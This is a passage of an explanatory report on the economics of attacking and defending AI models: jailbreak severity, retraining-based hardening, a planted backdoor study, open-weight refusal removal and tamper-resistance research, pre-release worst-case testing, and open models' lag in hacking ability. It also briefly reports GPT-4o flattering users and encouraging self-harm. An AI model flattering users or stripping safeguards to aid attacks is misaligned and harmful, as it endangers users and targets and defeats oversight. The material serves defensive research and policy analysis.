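Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it before then would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak's severity on this scale therefore falls as other tools become able to find the same flaws, even if the developer never fixes the jailbreak.

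### Fixing a model compared with fixing software

Unlike most software fixes, retraining a model only lowers the chance that an attack works. If it cuts the chance per try from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, an attacker who pays a cent per try now expects to spend $100 instead of $10. That may deter someone who wants a single answer, but it is unlikely to deter someone who wants a jailbreak to use for months.

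The protection also weakens as attacks become less like those in the training data. When Howe and colleagues moved the attack text slightly within the input, the larger hardened models kept most of their resistance and the smaller ones kept less. When they moved it further, no model resisted reliably. Hardening therefore doesn't rule out this kind of attack the way a memory-safe language rules out most memory errors.

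Hardening can make some attacks easier. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared the open model Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. Two kinds of attack became 43% and 16% more expensive, but the success rate of a third kind rose from 36% to 67%. Results for commercial models have also been uneven. In tests by FAR.AI's expert, the number of universal jailbreaks for biology fell from ten in Grok 4.3 to none in Grok 4.5, but the number in each of the other four subjects stayed the same or rose.

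Finding a specific weakness still helps defenders repair it. In another experiment, Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger sets off, in models of five sizes. When the defender knew the trigger, 128 to 256 training examples removed the behavior. General safety training without knowledge of the trigger left it in place in four of the five models. This is a good reason to spend money on automated searches, even though each repair is narrow.

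A company that hosts its own model can install a fix much more easily than most software makers can. It can update the model or its filters for every user at once, as OpenAI did with Atlas, so there is no patch gap of weeks or months. Outsiders also can't compare the old and new versions, although they can keep sending inputs to see what still works.

The company can also watch for attacks and ban the people behind them. Suppose each try succeeds with probability $p$, and each failed try leads to a ban with probability $b$. The chance of succeeding before the ban is

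$$\frac{p}{p + b(1 - p)}$$

If $p$ is 0.001 and $b$ is 0.01, this is about 9%, whereas an attacker who could keep trying forever would eventually succeed. The attacker can open new accounts but will need 11 on average. If each costs $20 to set up, they add $220 to the expected cost of a jailbreak, compared with $10 for the tries at a cent each. Identity checks that make new accounts harder to get can therefore protect a model better than a modest improvement in its training.

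Attackers can avoid some of this risk by practicing on a model they run themselves. Attacks that Ehghaghi and colleagues developed on one open model worked on another for 15% of the harmful requests. Attackers can also switch to a company with weaker safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute expects that safeguards can delay but not prevent misuse of a new ability, because the cost of building a model with the same ability keeps falling. The delay gives defenders time to prepare before attackers can get a similar model without effective safeguards.

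## Open-weight models: cheaper tools and safeguards that cannot be recalled

An attacker who can't get past a hosted model's safeguards can often download a different model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can run and alter it. The model is hard to protect from attack because the developer can't monitor or fix the copies. Even an unaltered copy gives attackers and defenders cheap help with ordinary software.

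### Attacks accumulate and repairs stop

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that a company can no longer update a model or ban attackers once people can download it. Users can switch off any filter that runs beside the model, nobody else sees their queries, and nobody can recall the copies. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's hosted model GPT-4o flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model from August 2025, which people download more than three million times a month.

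Ordinary software also leaves its maker's control, but most owners of a vulnerable browser want the fix. Someone who uses a model to plan an attack has no reason to install a version that refuses more requests, so the patch gap for this kind of flaw never closes. A new version helps users who want the protection, such as a company whose customer-service agent has to resist prompt injection, but attackers can still practice on an exact copy of the company's model for as long as they like without risking a ban.

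A simple model shows how much the lack of repair matters. Suppose attackers together find universal jailbreaks for a model at an average rate of $\lambda$ a month. If the host takes $r$ months on average to close each one, and attackers then have to find another, a working jailbreak exists for this share of the time:

$$\frac{\lambda r}{1 + \lambda r}$$

For a downloaded copy, which the developer can't repair, the chance that someone has found a jailbreak after $t$ months is

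$$1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

The numbers in the table are invented.

| Case | Hosted model: share of time with a working jailbreak | Downloaded copy: after 1 month | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jailbreak every two months, closed in 15 days | 20% | 39% | 95% |
| Attackers ten times faster | 71% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Attackers and repair both ten times faster | 20% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A host that automates repairs to its model can keep up with attackers who automate their search for weaknesses. After an open release, those repairs can't reach the copies people have already downloaded, so only the attackers' automation affects them.

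Many attackers don't need a jailbreak, because anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove safeguards that the developer added late in training. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already published thousands of text models altered in this way.

### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

Researchers call such changes tampering, and several groups have tried to build models that resist it. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models were versions that other researchers had hardened against it. The study adjusted each attack to each model over 40 trials and excluded results in which the model lost more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. At least one attack worked well on each model, including the hardened ones, producing a score above 0.74 on a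 scale from 0 to 1 for how fully the model helps with harmful requests.

Casper and colleagues write that the people who design these defenses often say the defenses resist retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but that the best ones last only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. (A step is one small adjustment of the parameters.) A defense tested only by its designers therefore deserves some suspicion.

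A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text related to biological threats. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two suspicious terms, about 8% of the main training text. A gentler version used a second filter to restore harmless documents in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests.

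The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Defenses added after training failed more than ten times sooner. But the retraining took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed $3 an hour for each. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be the larger obstacle, since the harmless stand-in datasets and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make.

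Filtering therefore mostly raises an attacker's fixed cost. One group has to collect the missing material and retrain the model, but if it publishes the result, everyone else gets the altered model for free. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies with a question. An additional safeguard helped against this, but no combination of defenses that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied documents.

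In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged the main result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that a model's ignorance of a subject doesn't determine how fast it can learn the subject, and they prove this by constructing a simple model that contains no information about a task but masters it in one step. They then applied a mathematical change to the published *Deep Ignorance* models that takes little compute and leaves a model's answers the same but affects how quickly it learns. After a short period of retraining on quiz questions, the filtered model with this change answered 69.3% of those questions correctly, compared with 58.5% without the change and practically the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%.

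Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance. Their figures are less clear for questions the models had not been trained on. On these, the filtered model's score rose from 45% to 54% after retraining, while the unfiltered model scored 60%, so more than a third of the gap remained. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the retraining lasted 293 steps, far fewer than the 10,000 in the original study. The result still shows that the number of steps an attacker needs is a fragile measure of safety, because a change that takes little effort can alter it substantially.

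In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond leaving text out. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the fifth of the training text most related to it. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took a step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how much medical text an attacker needs to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one.

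| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million | 3-fold |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4-fold |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14-fold |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20-fold |

The advantage grows with model size, which is encouraging, although Glarou and Jaggi used slightly different settings for the largest model. But the absolute amounts are tiny, and an attacker could still manage them easily. Two million tokens is about as much text as 15 to 20 novels, or 0.01% of the text the largest model was trained on.

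These methods also suit biology better than hacking. Detailed knowledge of a pathogen comes from a small set of documents that a filter can find. Attacking software mostly requires a model to understand code and reason about it, the same abilities that make it useful to programmers. Zhuo and colleagues argue that removing examples of exploits from the training data therefore leaves the ability to hack largely intact. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate attack from defense in hacking. Lasting safeguards have so far changed the costs of attacking ordinary software very little.

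### Testing the worst case before release

Because a developer can't recall an open-weight model, it has good reason to test before release how dangerous an attacker could make it. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assumed an expert attacker who could spend more than a million dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they removed the model's refusals and then made it as capable as they could in biology and hacking.

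The researchers trained the hacking version on 264 practice challenges. On professional-level challenges, its score rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below that of OpenAI's closed model o3. It could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals did not help, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. The researchers estimate that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker might accept that many tries when searching open-source code in private, but probably not when trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

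Retraining made more difference in biology, though the model still did no better than o3 on most tests. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company decided to release the model after concluding that attackers could not raise it to the level that the company classes as high-risk, and that the release would not significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

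Comparing a model with what is already available makes sense for a single release, because withholding the model achieves little if an equally capable one can already be downloaded. Over many releases, the comparison doesn't limit how capable open models become. If each new model may be 5% better than the best open one so far, ten releases in a row produce a 63% improvement, even though no single release stands out. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend also judging the absolute risk.

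Tests before release are also limited to the retraining methods known at the time, whereas attackers can apply later methods to the same weights. Still, a developer that runs these tests has some evidence for its release decision. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open models are less capable than the best closed ones, and researchers express the difference as a lag in months. They find a closed model that scored about as well as the open one and count how much earlier it came out. Recent estimates come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

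| Source | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | General, for DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| AISI, for most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, for GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because the organizations use different tests and models. AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed, while Epoch AI's estimates of the lag in general ability grew slightly.

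A past lag measured this way doesn't predict how long open models will take to match today's best closed model, because that model may have made an unusually large jump. AISI makes this point about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps it has seen.

A joint test by UK AISI and CAISI (2026) gives an idea of how far open models still trailed closed ones that summer. The two institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. On ExploitBench, the set of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the engine, while the best closed models did so for 20 flaws on average. In the simulated company network with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best closed models and 11 for GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in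 June. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't prevent it from trying. Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, had averaged 16 steps and never finished, so on this test Kimi K3 was about five months behind the closed models.

By autumn, an open model could write browser exploits too. Epoch AI reported on October 29 that, for six Firefox releases, GLM 5.3 had turned the fixes into working exploits before users could install each release. The exploits cost roughly $1,000 each and needed one click by the victim. Less than seven months earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, the first model to do well at this kind of work.

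### What the cheaper models cost to use

AISI also compared the cost per solution of two models on hacking tasks that both solved every time, using the developers' advertised prices.

| Closed model | Open model | Cost per task, closed | Cost per task, open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 45 times cheaper than a closed model of similar ability. AISI compared only tasks that neither model ever failed, so the figures describe work that is easy for these models. On harder tasks, if the price ratio stayed the same, DeepSeek V4 Pro would still cost less per success as long as it was more than a forty-fifth as likely to succeed as the closed model. Its low price doesn't help where it can't succeed at all, as in the later stages of a long network attack.

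The saving matters more to an attacker than to a defender, because the defender still has to check every report. If each check costs $50 or more, the defender's combined cost falls by at most a fifth.

Defenders can also save money on the software that gives the model tools and checks its findings. The finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge published their systems for anyone to use, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that these are far cheaper to run than the leading companies' products. After the contest, DARPA offered the teams another $1.4 million to find and fix flaws in important real software. By March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite, and had earned $830,000 in prizes, or $10,000 per vulnerability. The prize money is not a measure of what the systems cost to run.

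Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits, which came second in the contest and offers a free competing tool, says that companies might spend $50,000 or $75,000 searching with Claude and find only uninformative bugs. A low price has not been enough to persuade the organizations that need help most. Theori, which came third and sells its system, had agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators didn't understand how the tools would work in their systems, some thought their own staff were sufficient, and others couldn't get permission.

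### What a lag of several months is worth

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. The earlier race model gives a rough estimate of how much this time helps. Suppose each side would find a given flaw at an average rate of ten a year, the faster of the two speeds used before. The defender starts when the closed model comes out, and the attacker starts when an open model catches up. The table shows the chance that the defender installs a fix before the attacker finds the flaw.

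| Lag of open models | Fix takes 3 months to reach users | Fix takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 22% | 2% |
| 4 months | 78% | 9% |
| 7 months | 98% | 78% |
| 10 months | over 99% | 98% |

With a lag of four to seven months, defenders who take three months to install a fix are fairly safe, and those who take six months may not be. The slower group can reduce its risk by installing fixes sooner, since it has no control over the lag.

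The calculation overstates the defenders' advantage in two ways. It assumes that they can use the closed model from the first day, but only selected organizations got early access through Project Glasswing. If the lag is seven months, an organization that waits three months for access has four months before the open model arrives. The calculation also assumes that attackers can't use closed models, although some do through jailbreaks or illegal resellers. On the other hand, defenders may have a still better model by the time the open one arrives.

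Better supporting software can shorten the lag without any new training. Iozzo, in *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, reports that open models trailed Anthropic's Opus on harder targets, but good supporting software closed most of the gap. The last phase of training also made a large difference. GLM-5.1 matched Opus throughout, although it shares a base model with GLM-5. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models it tested, so the lag might be somewhat shorter for a determined attacker.

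Distillation, training one model on the answers of another, may also shorten the lag. A US government science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic, and The Decoder writes that Kimi K3's results fit the accusation. Distillation can't copy skills that the other model refuses to demonstrate, which could explain why Kimi K3 did relatively badly at writing exploits. The lag should grow if closed companies get better at preventing distillation, or if developers stop publishing the weights of their most capable models.

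### The case for open tools

Keeping capable models closed also has disadvantages for defenders. Despite its warnings, AISI lists several benefits of open models. An organization can run one on its own machines without sending confidential code to another company, adapt it to a particular task, and rely on it not to change. Pesoli and colleagues argue that defenders can't safely let a few companies control the cost of their tools, their access to them, their ability to inspect them, and their independence.

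Access to leading models is a practical concern. The White House has already kept one of Anthropic's models from users outside the United States, and the filters on leading models block much legitimate security testing. A small company in another country might fail to qualify for special access, or lose it in the middle of an investigation, but nobody can take away a model it has downloaded.

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do.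 Both may be right, but about different defenders. Hugging Face has engineers who can put a new tool to use during an attack, while a hospital with old equipment gains little from a free model unless someone else runs it.

Open weights also let outsiders test safeguards, as happened in the research on lasting safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models, so Rosati and colleagues could find a weakness in the result within about a year. If a company had made the same claim about a closed model, outsiders would have had to trust it or ask for access. The discovery can't improve the copies already in circulation, but it can keep other developers from relying on a weak defense.

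However, open-weight models are not always affordable to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. At one byte per parameter, it would fill the memory of 35 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each. Most small defenders would have to rent such a model from a hosting service, losing some of the independence of running it themselves. But Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics processor lag the best models by a year or less.

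### Who pays for each way of limiting the risk

Developers, hosting services and governments have several practical options, which differ mainly in whose costs they change.

| Option | Who pays | Effect on costs | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The developer, and users who have to wait | Attackers get the weights later | Ends with the full release |
| Testing before release | The developer | None directly, but the developer may decide to withhold the model | Covers only known methods of retraining |
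| Filters at hosting services | The services and their customers | Renting a model for attacks gets harder | Attackers who run their own copies |
| Funding for maintainers | Governments, companies or donors | Fixes cost maintainers less | Users who don't install the fixes |

In a staged release, the developer first offers the model as a hosted service or to a limited group, and publishes the weights later. This gives the developer time to notice misuse and change its plans, and gives defenders a head start. Casper and colleagues also discuss technical options between hosting a model and fully releasing it. A developer could keep some layers of the model on its own servers, but this slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. A developer could also encrypt the whole model so that it works only with the developer's help, but this is practical only for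 models with tens of millions of parameters, far smaller than any discussed here.

Testing a model before release costs little compared with training it, but it makes a difference only if the developer is willing to act on a bad result. Governments can make that more likely by requiring the tests or running them. In August 2026, The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary reviews of hacking risk covered some closed models but apparently no open ones. AISI and CAISI did test the open model Kimi K3, and Moonshot published its weights after the tests.

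Filters at hosting services affect attackers who need a very large model and can't afford the hardware to run it. Kimi K3's license requires larger businesses that offer the model as a service to have a separate agreement with its developer, Moonshot. Moonshot could make filtering a condition, but attackers would then look for a service that ignores the license. Filters would also block some legitimate security work, as they do on closed models. If consumer hardware can run equally capable models within a year or so, filters would delay these attackers' unfiltered access to any given level of ability by about that long.

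Funding for maintainers, by contrast, doesn't depend on controlling the model. Once a flaw is fixed, attackers can't exploit it, whether they use an open model, a closed one or none. If preparing and releasing a fix takes eight hours at $150 an hour, as assumed earlier, the $830,000 that DARPA paid for finding and fixing flaws would cover about 690 fixes.
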